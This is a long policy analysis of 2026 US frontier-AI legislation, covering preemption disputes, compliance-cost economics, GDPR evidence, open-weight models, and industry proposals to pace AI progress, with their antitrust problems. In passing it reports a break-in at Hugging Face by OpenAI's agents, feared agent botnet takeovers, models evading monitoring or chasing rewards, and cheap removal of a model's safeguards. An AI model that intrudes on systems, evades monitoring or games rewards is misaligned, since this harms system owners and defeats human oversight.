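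Anthropic's June framework said that Congress should override state law only if it passed a "rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals. Alex Bores argued that the October draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so it shouldn't override any of them. This is the most damaging of the criticisms because it doesn't depend on any judgment about Anthropic's motives.

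Mother Jones objected that Anthropic's draft wouldn't let the government act against a model that might kill only a few people, and that its list of harms left out others such as AI-powered fraud. The first objection is weaker as a comparison with the rival FRONTIER Act, whose emergency powers use the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The main difference is who decides whether to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, after giving the developer a chance to respond unless the danger is too imminent to wait. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must first persuade a judge.

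Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. CNA notes that in June the US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock thought that someone who took safety seriously might still limit these powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic's interest and a legitimate worry about political abuse could each have led to this clause, so the clause alone isn't evidence of which one did.

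Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October, and Mowshowitz reprinted most of his statement with objections. Cimino said that any preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the draft let states protect children and whistleblowers and keep their common law on liability. He said Anthropic would reword the draft to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The threshold came from California law, he explained, and it was probably time to reconsider it. California, however, uses those figures only to define the risks a company must plan for, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model.

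Cimino also pointed to additions since the summer's incidents, including one that lets courts halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz agreed this was a big improvement, but said the break-in at Hugging Face would still not meet the threshold, because it caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage.

Some critics also thought the draft too strict. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, David Sacks said the draft's lower threshold for counting a system as frontier could catch much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, said by contrast that the draft did too little for public safety.

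The draft is weak evidence for the deflection claim. Almost all the state authority it would remove concerns catastrophic risk, and states could still regulate companion chatbots for children or sue over a faulty product. Ordinary criminal and consumer law would still cover the fraud that Mother Jones mentions. The critics' strongest argument is that Anthropic tried to replace stronger frontier rules with weaker ones. If the attempt succeeded and the stronger rules better served the public interest, that would be corrosive capture of the frontier rules themselves.

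### Who wants which powers left to the states

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept preemption on frontier risks but differ on the terms. OpenAI wants a single national standard. In its June framework, Anthropic called for a strong federal law first, and even then would limit preemption to the specific functions Congress takes over and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. The October draft suggests that Anthropic will accept less than that. Cimino gave a reason, saying that some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about passing any AI law that doesn't constrain regulation somewhere.

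Andreessen Horowitz says government should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone, which is close to the dividing line in the June draft. If the firm followed this principle, it would leave states free to regulate chatbots and hiring tools. But the American Innovators Network, which the firm helps to lead, campaigned against AB 1064 and opposed SB 1119, and both bills govern how companies offer chatbots to children. Critics say the frontier developers support rules in one place and resist them in another. That criticism fits the investors at least as well, because they recommend rules on use when the subject is models and then oppose particular rules on use.

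State attorneys general have the most to lose from broad preemption, because they enforce the laws it would remove. In return, the FRONTIER Act would give those who opt in the auditors' reports and let them sue very large developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, except while the federal government has its own case over the same violation. They could then enforce the federal standard but no longer a stricter state one.

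Some states are already using general law instead. By October eight states were suing OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reports that they were asking courts to stop it testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. That request would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which protects general state laws and whose limits on who may suspend a model apply to federal officials. It might not survive Anthropic's draft, if Calvin reads the draft correctly, but Anthropic has promised to revise its preemption wording.

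### The clause that would confirm the deflection claim

A frontier bill would make the deflection claim true as a matter of law if it stopped states from regulating how companies sell or use AI and put no federal product rule in place of the state rules. Other documents already contain such wording. The 2025 moratorium covered automated decision systems, and the White House framework would protect the use of AI for any activity that is lawful without it. A company that accepted frontier testing in exchange for either provision would be free of most state product law. If the company had asked for the provision, its support for frontier rules would look like a trade for that exemption.

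A safe harbour could have much the same effect. If passing a frontier audit counted as meeting a developer's other legal duties, the developer could cite the audit as a defence when parents sued over a chatbot. Anthropic's June framework rules this out, and OpenAI opposes blanket safe harbours in its blueprint. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed and then disowned, came closer, but it protected developers from liability only for catastrophes.

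A clause overriding state rules on existing products would most likely be added in a late compromise. Semafor reported in September (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill that sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Members who want to eliminate state laws could demand broader preemption in exchange for voting for frontier-model duties.

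The FRONTIER Act overrides state audit rules only where the audit concerns catastrophic risk. Deleting that one qualification would make the clause also override a state's requirement that the developer of a hiring model have an outside auditor check it for racial bias.

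## Whether frontier rules make it harder to enter the market

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) works out when this happens and compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until smaller ones give up. Predatory pricing is expensive because the large firm loses money faster than its victims do. Raising a rival's costs is profitable sooner because a competitor with higher costs sells less straight away. The leader can then raise its price or take customers even if nobody leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

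### When a leader profits from a costly rule

In Salop and Scheffman's model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. When a new rule raises every firm's costs, a leader that keeps selling the same amount gains if the market price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. For example, if complying adds 10 cents to the leader's cost per unit but the rule lets it charge 30 cents more, a leader selling a billion units a year earns an extra $200 million a year.

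How far the price rises depends on the small firms and the customers. For each dollar that the rule adds to the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more customer, the price the leader can charge rises by

(1 − m)s / [(1 − m)s + d]

dollars. Here m is the leader's market share, s is the percentage by which small firms expand output when the price rises by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. With a market share of 60 percent, an s of 2 and a d of 1, the price rises by 44 cents. If customers are quicker to cut back and d is 4, it rises by only 17 cents. If customers would leave at the slightest increase, the price can't rise at all and the leader simply pays for the rule. Good models that a frontier rule doesn't cover would push the market in that direction, because customers could switch to them.

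A safety plan or a yearly audit is mostly a fixed cost. It doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so the formula gives no price rise. Such a rule helps the leading companies only if the cost is large enough to drive smaller firms out or stop new ones from entering, which Salop and Scheffman also allow for. The entrenchment claim therefore depends on how large the cost is relative to the budget of a company deciding whether to enter.

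Some economists doubt that firms often manage to exclude rivals this way. The Cato Institute's *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, written after American antitrust officials took up the idea in 1989, argues that such theories are no more valid than the predatory pricing theories economists had widely abandoned.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier rule costs every developer $5 million a year, the pay of ten specialists at $500,000 each. Suppose also that three developers spend $10 billion, $100 million and $5 million a year on AI, and that only the largest has annual revenue above $500 million.

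| Developer's yearly spending | Cost with no exemption | Share of spending | Cost if only firms with revenue above $500 million pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | 0.05% | $5 million |
| $100 million | $5 million | 5% | Nothing |
| $5 million | $5 million | 100% | Nothing |

With no exemption, the smallest developer must double its budget or close. The middle one must raise more money or cut its research by 5%. The cost would barely affect the largest, which might gain the customers of any firm that closed. With the revenue threshold, only the largest pays, so the rule slightly favours its smaller rivals.

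A threshold can also discourage a firm just below it from growing. A company with revenue of exactly $500 million pays nothing, but one more dollar of sales costs it $5 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in sales to recover that cost. A company that expects to finish the year with revenue between $500 million and $525 million would therefore do better to stay at $500 million. That could matter to a business with flat sales, but a company whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in less than four weeks, and one that hopes to overtake OpenAI is unlikely to stop growing to save $5 million.

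Fast-growing firms may have more trouble finding staff than money. *What Counts as an AI Startup*, from the policy newsletter of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites a company that reached $500 million in annualised revenue after about 15 months with few employees, and objects that California's law, SB 53, would put it in the same category as Google. It also grants that such successful companies can usually afford lawyers. But a company with high revenue comes under SB 53 only if it has also trained a frontier model, and many AI start-ups grow quickly by building on models they rent. Under New York's law, too, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

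### Whom the laws cover

The main frontier rules use different coverage thresholds. The last column gives rough estimates because developers rarely publish how much computing they used.

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Likely coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office | None | About 18 models in May 2026 |
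| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | None | At most three models, from two companies |
| SB 53, strictest duties | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Two to eight companies |
| RAISE Act as amended, strictest duties | More than 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | Two to eight companies |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | None | At least two companies |
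| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Possibly a few more than SB 53's strictest duties |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | No more than SB 53's strictest duties |

The model counts are Epoch AI's estimates, as CSIS reports them. The three models above 10^26 operations are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* instead estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model reaches 10^26 operations, which contradicts Epoch's figures and would mean the law covers no company. The estimate of five to eight makes sense as a count of rich companies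 that build very large models, and releases since May have probably moved the true number closer to it.

The strictest duties apply to few companies, but the lighter ones apply to more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must publish a report giving a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, which most developers would tell their customers anyway.

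New York's amendment to the RAISE Act made its threshold more favorable to new companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment replaced a computing-based test for who counted as a large developer with one based on revenue. Under the old test, a start-up with an expensive model and no sales could have been a large developer. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

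The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a much lower revenue threshold for its middle tier than the states do: $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year. A newcomer that earned $20 million and spent $400 million on AI a year for three years would be exempt from California's strictest duties, but would count as large under the federal bill if it had trained a frontier model. It would have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee and hire an outside auditor every year. After the law's first year, a company would have 90 days to begin complying once it first crossed the threshold. California gives more warning because it looks at the previous calendar year.

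The federal bill is also harsher on the smallest developers it covers. They must produce transparency reports and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a violation can cost up to $1 million a day. California's penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply to large developers. Investors in a small laboratory would have to consider the risk of the maximum federal penalty, even if a prosecutor never sought it.

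Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies in the top tier need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The newsletter amuse warns that the bill could ration the right to compete, but concedes that a "garage lab" would not face a licensing board on its first day. Its concern is a shortage of qualified assessors. The bill also counts affiliates, so a large company could not escape a tier by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

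### What compliance costs

The available estimates of compliance costs come from other kinds of law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* collects several. California put the initial cost of its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, but that law covers businesses of every kind across the state, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of a rule for a handful of AI developers. Another study estimated that an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on complying with regulation. At that rate, a developer with a $500 million payroll would spend $6.7 million a year on all regulation, which suggests that $5 million for one frontier law is not an obviously low guess.

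Training a frontier model costs far more. A run at the threshold of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so a $5 million bill would have been 5 percent of that. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests limit the burden further. A company in the middle tier has spent at least $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, so $5 million is at most 1.5 percent of its average yearly spending. In the top tier, the figure is at most 0.15 percent. If audits and staff cost four times as much, a company at the bottom of the middle tier would spend 6 percent of its yearly average on them.

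Waiting for permission to release a model could cost a developer more than paperwork. A developer that spends $333 million a year spends about $28 million a month, so a one-month wait would cost as much as several years of the $5 million bill. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework and doesn't have to come before a release. A licensing system that required approval first, like the one Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023, would expose newcomers to the risk of delay, and they usually have fewer other products to sell while they wait.

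Frontier developers also face large barriers unrelated to regulation. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* argues that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Training is expensive and serving each customer is cheap, so average cost falls as sales grow. Scarce talent, data and computing power also make entry harder. The paper expects intense competition behind the frontier. A few million dollars in compliance costs would therefore change little at the frontier, but could do much more damage if a law without a size exemption also covered cheaper models.

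### What happened under the GDPR

Economists have studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data and covers small firms as well as large ones. Regulators began to enforce it in May 2018. It applies to firms anywhere that handle the data of EU residents, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018 as if from France, recording which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors and the vendor market was 17 percent more concentrated. Websites tended to drop small vendors and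 keep the largest, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. In advertising, vendor use fell by 24 percent and concentration rose by 25.3 percent.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels overall, though advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust the first-week figures more, because websites had been adding vendors for years and there was no clean comparison group for longer periods. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some of the recovery may reflect weak enforcement. The study doesn't measure what websites paid, so it doesn't show that the large vendors used their position to raise prices.

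Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out more than a third of available apps when it took effect, and that the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent.

Janßen and colleagues give different explanations for the withdrawal of existing apps and the fall in new ones. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and withdraws it if that won't cover the cost of compliance. Someone planning a new app has to guess what it will earn, so higher costs stop some apps that would have failed and others that would have become popular. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* summarises their finding that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than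 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the long-run loss to users at 32 percent of consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay. That estimate excludes any gains in privacy.

The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019, and 85 percent named administrative burdens as a difficulty of complying with the GDPR. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. The survey didn't include developers who had already left the business, so it may understate the effect. But the GDPR applied so widely that the researchers had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison, which makes it hard to rule out other causes for the timing.

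The GDPR is an imperfect guide to frontier rules, mainly because it gives small firms little relief. A student with one app had to comply, as did Google. A law like SB 53 puts its main costs on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so an unknown newcomer doesn't face them. The GDPR also restricted the data that many apps relied on to sell advertising, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't reduce what a developer earns from each customer. Training a model with 10^26 operations also takes far more money than launching a typical app. About 200,000 new apps entered the Play Store each quarter in 2016 and 2017, many of them presumably on small budgets that a few thousand dollars in legal fees could use up.

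Even so, one finding from the app study applies to AI. If nobody can predict which newcomers will succeed, a rule that stops half of them will probably stop some of the best, which is a good reason not to put the full set of frontier duties on small developers.

### Costs that reach exempt companies

An exemption does not stop a small developer's customers from asking it to meet the same requirements. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, a law firm's guide for businesses, says the act may still affect companies outside it through "vendor diligence", the checks buyers make on suppliers. For example, a bank that gets an audited safety report from a large developer may start asking every developer for one. An exempt start-up would then have to pay for an audit or lose the contract.

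Johnson and colleagues suggest that something similar happened under the GDPR. Websites may have kept the biggest vendors partly because they expected those vendors to comply better, which would reduce the websites' own legal risk. Even without a frontier law, banks and hospitals might ask AI suppliers for evidence of safety, and a common standard could save a small supplier from answering a different questionnaire for each customer. It is too early to know which effect is larger in New York, where enforcement begins in January 2027.

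Thresholds can also become outdated, as Andrew Ng warned, and cover companies that legislators meant to exempt. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its thresholds at least every two years, and allows it to raise them in response to cheaper computing, more efficient algorithms or inflation. The department can't lower them, though, so it couldn't extend the rules to smaller models if they became dangerous, which was one of Newsom's worries about SB 1047. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can add a model below 10^25 operations to the strictest group.

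California leaves more to its legislature. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Neither system raises a threshold automatically. If officials or legislators neglect to update the thresholds, the burden falls on newcomers, and the established companies have little reason to complain on their behalf.

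A firm near a threshold may not know whether it is above or below it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that developers have no standard method for deciding which activities count towards a total. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether to include a failed run or the compute another model used to generate training data. A company at nine-tenths of the threshold needs legal advice on this question, which a company at ten times the threshold can ignore. The paper found only two earlier public sets of guidelines, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents major technology companies. An established developer could gain by writing the measurement method, even without lobbying for a strict law.

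### Developers of open-weight models

SB 1047's shutdown requirement was the hardest for open-weight developers to meet. CSIS reads it as covering derivatives (copies and modified versions), while Bengio thought it covered only the copies a developer still controlled. The later state laws instead require developers to publish documents and report incidents, which an open-weight developer can do as easily as a closed one of the same size.

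The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for open models. Its cybersecurity provision applies only to "nonpublic model weights", so it doesn't require developers to protect weights they have released. But releasing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment and a new public report, because the bill lists it as an example of a substantial modification. Other parts of the bill seem written for closed models. A large developer must keep its audit reports for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years, and a model that anyone can copy may stay in use forever, though storing the files would cost almost nothing. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, including "loss of control" of a model, and the bill doesn't explain what that means once the weights are public.

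The bill is also unclear about companies that adapt someone else's open model. Its count of operations includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is further training for a new purpose. Suppose a developer releases an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a start-up spends $50,000 adapting it for lawyers. On one reading, the start-up has now trained a frontier model and must produce a transparency report, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. On another, the earlier run counts only if the start-up did it itself. The sponsors probably intend the second reading, since they designed the tiers to spare small companies, but adding a sentence to clarify this would remove a deterrent to building on open models.

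A licensed assessor must decide whether a top-tier company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and open-weight developers have the most to lose from that judgement. In an experiment that Arbel and colleagues describe, removing a Meta model's safeguards cost only about $200, so an assessor can't assume that an open model's safeguards will survive. The assessor might recommend a correction that the developer could make only by withholding the weights. Meta is much more likely than a start-up to face that judgement because its revenue is large. But if Meta responded by releasing fewer open models, the start-ups that build on them would lose a cheap alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. So a rule that exempts every small company could still reduce competition.

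For now, Epoch estimates that most large models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so nearly all open-weight developers can compete without these costs. Their prices also limit what the leading companies can charge. Under Salop and Scheffman's formula, a leader has a harder time profiting from a rule it pays for when customers can switch to an exempt model.

### Whether AI will do the paperwork

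Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks that compliance costs will soon stop mattering. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), he writes that "regulatory compliance is now basically free" because language models can read rules, summarise data, write risk assessments and prepare staff training. He reviews the duties in the EU AI Act and finds that AI could at least partly automate each one. He expects cheap consultancies to offer automated compliance to small firms, which would remove much of the advantage that large firms get from their legal departments.

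Ohm is writing about the work of complying with a law, which he separates from the changes in behaviour the law requires. AI can write the report on a ban, but it can't make the ban cheap for a company that has to stop selling something. He also excludes rules that require people to consult one another, such as review by a board, and he accepts that compliance with vague laws will be hard to automate. He doesn't measure what companies have saved. He answers sceptics by saying that if AI is too unreliable for routine compliance work, it needs strict regulation anyway. That may be a good argument for regulating AI, but it wouldn't help a small developer that still had to pay people to do the work.

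Cheaper compliance can also lead courts and legislators to demand more. Ohm gives the example of a German copyright case about LAION, a non-profit that compiled links to images that developers use to train AI. European law lets copyright owners opt out of some kinds of data mining in a "machine readable" form. A Hamburg court reasoned that ordinary terms of service could qualify, because AI can now read them. AI therefore made the duty to respect opt-outs both easier to perform and broader. Ohm also warns that cheap compliance could tempt governments to write laws too complicated for people to understand.

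Small frontier developers have the kind of duties that AI automates most easily, such as writing a transparency report about facts they already have. Audits are harder to automate fully. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act require an independent auditor, and the federal bill also requires the names of the people who took part and a lead auditor's signature. AI might do much of an auditor's work, but somebody must still take responsibility for the result. The audit duties fall on companies that can afford them, so automation should reduce the burden proportionally more for newcomers than for the leaders, unless the leaders keep their best models for themselves.

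*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes that legislators delay some rules until AI can do most of the work of complying with them. The delay would help smaller companies, though no technology can shorten a compulsory waiting period, and some safety testing needs human testers. It would be a risky way to time frontier rules, because models that can run safety evaluations and monitor for incidents with little human help would probably be among the most capable ever built. The rules might not take effect until the models they were meant to check were already in use.

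## Limits on the pace of AI and licensed evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, leading companies began asking for limits such as waiting periods and licences, which raise a greater concern about competition than disclosure laws do. A company that must publish a safety plan can still build whatever it likes, and a newcomer with enough money can always comply. AI may soon write a developer's safety reports, but it can't shorten a waiting period or issue a licence. A cap on capability stops a newcomer however much it spends, and whoever approves new models helps decide which companies compete at the frontier.

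### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) told his own industry to slow down. He wrote that since about that summer AI had been speeding up the development of new AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also cited a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

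Amodei wanted each frontier company to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not ask for a halt, and he thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

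Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter. Those who agreed did so to different things. Altman promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which commits him to no particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

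The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November and set out five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed outside testers would examine models, with the power to block a release or internal training.
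- Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Above set levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

In June he had asked for a power to block or reverse releases. These principles would also cover models that are never released to the public. He also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, a stronger position than the one in the bill Anthropic had circulated in October.

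The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days but adopted one of 14 days at Anthropic. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Häggström was nearly speechless at the 14-day figure. He supposed, optimistically, that runaway self-improvement would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. On that assumption, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, and 90-day waits would add about a year and a half.

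### A cap measured by prediction

OpenAI proposed capping AI capability in two publications. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should measure their models by perplexity and agree on levels they would not pass until they could monitor AI better. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how far AI exceeds people in *People must remain in control of the future*. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it crossed each limit.

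Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the average of −ln p over a long text is its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would score 1.39. According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and OpenAI's latest models below 0.8.

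He didn't specify the level of the first limit, the milestone that would lift it, or who would verify the result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, and not the later gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities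 Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score. He would combine several checks, including benchmarks run after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

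Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but his objection has other support. Pachocki had conceded that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The article adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Companies could easily cheat on a limit that each measured with its own software.

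Training compute is an imperfect measure of whether a model is at the frontier. On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold that American frontier laws use to define a frontier model. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish repeated Anthropic's request for a threshold of 10^25 and said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company trains efficiently. If he is right, the request goes against Anthropic's interest, but he hasn't seen its rivals' figures.

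### The cartel charge

That September, David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of trying to form a cartel. The accusation has more force against these proposals than against a disclosure law. A cartel is a group of rivals who agree to limit what they sell, or fix its price, so that they can compete less. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards so that progress could continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". Cartel members get much the same assurance that nobody will take their customers while they hold back.

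Other critics with very different views raised similar concerns. Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of wanting to curb China's AI through "regulatory monopolies". *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video start-up, as complaining that the rules would let the established companies "close the club behind them". Le Pogam added that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, wants more regulation but distrusts the source of this proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he asks whether the industry should regulate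 itself at all.

A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want its rivals to slow down with it, so support for a joint limit isn't enough to tell whether a company is motivated by fear or greed. A company's unilateral actions are better evidence. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's six-week delay was costly, since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI says it hurt its competitive position by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. Shares move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the business.

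The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days shows how much restraint Anthropic will accept by itself. Such a gap is to be expected from a company worried about competitors, and it is a standard argument for a law that binds everyone. Voluntary promises also change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally.

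### When rivals may agree to slow down

Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging, and will require government support". The main obstacle is American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements among rivals to fix prices or restrict output as illegal regardless of any benefits. For other agreements, including many on technical standards, courts weigh the harms against the benefits. A promise not to train better models resembles a limit on output, while a promise to run the same safety test before release is closer to a technical standard.

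Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that, under the Sherman Act, an industry can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on cleaner air, and they settled that year. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would instead delay the product itself, to give safety work time to catch up. An antitrust court would still consider what customers lost from the delay.

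Companies don't need permission to slow down individually, as Anthropic did, or to lobby together for a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways hadn't broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt trucking firms. Amodei's legislative route avoids the antitrust problem that a private pact would create, because the companies don't have to agree on a waiting period if Congress sets one.

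The "common limits" that Pachocki and Altman want come closer to violating antitrust law. Kaplan describes a plan that laboratories "could individually use". That wording may help, but if executives negotiated the limits together and then announced them separately, a court could still infer an agreement.

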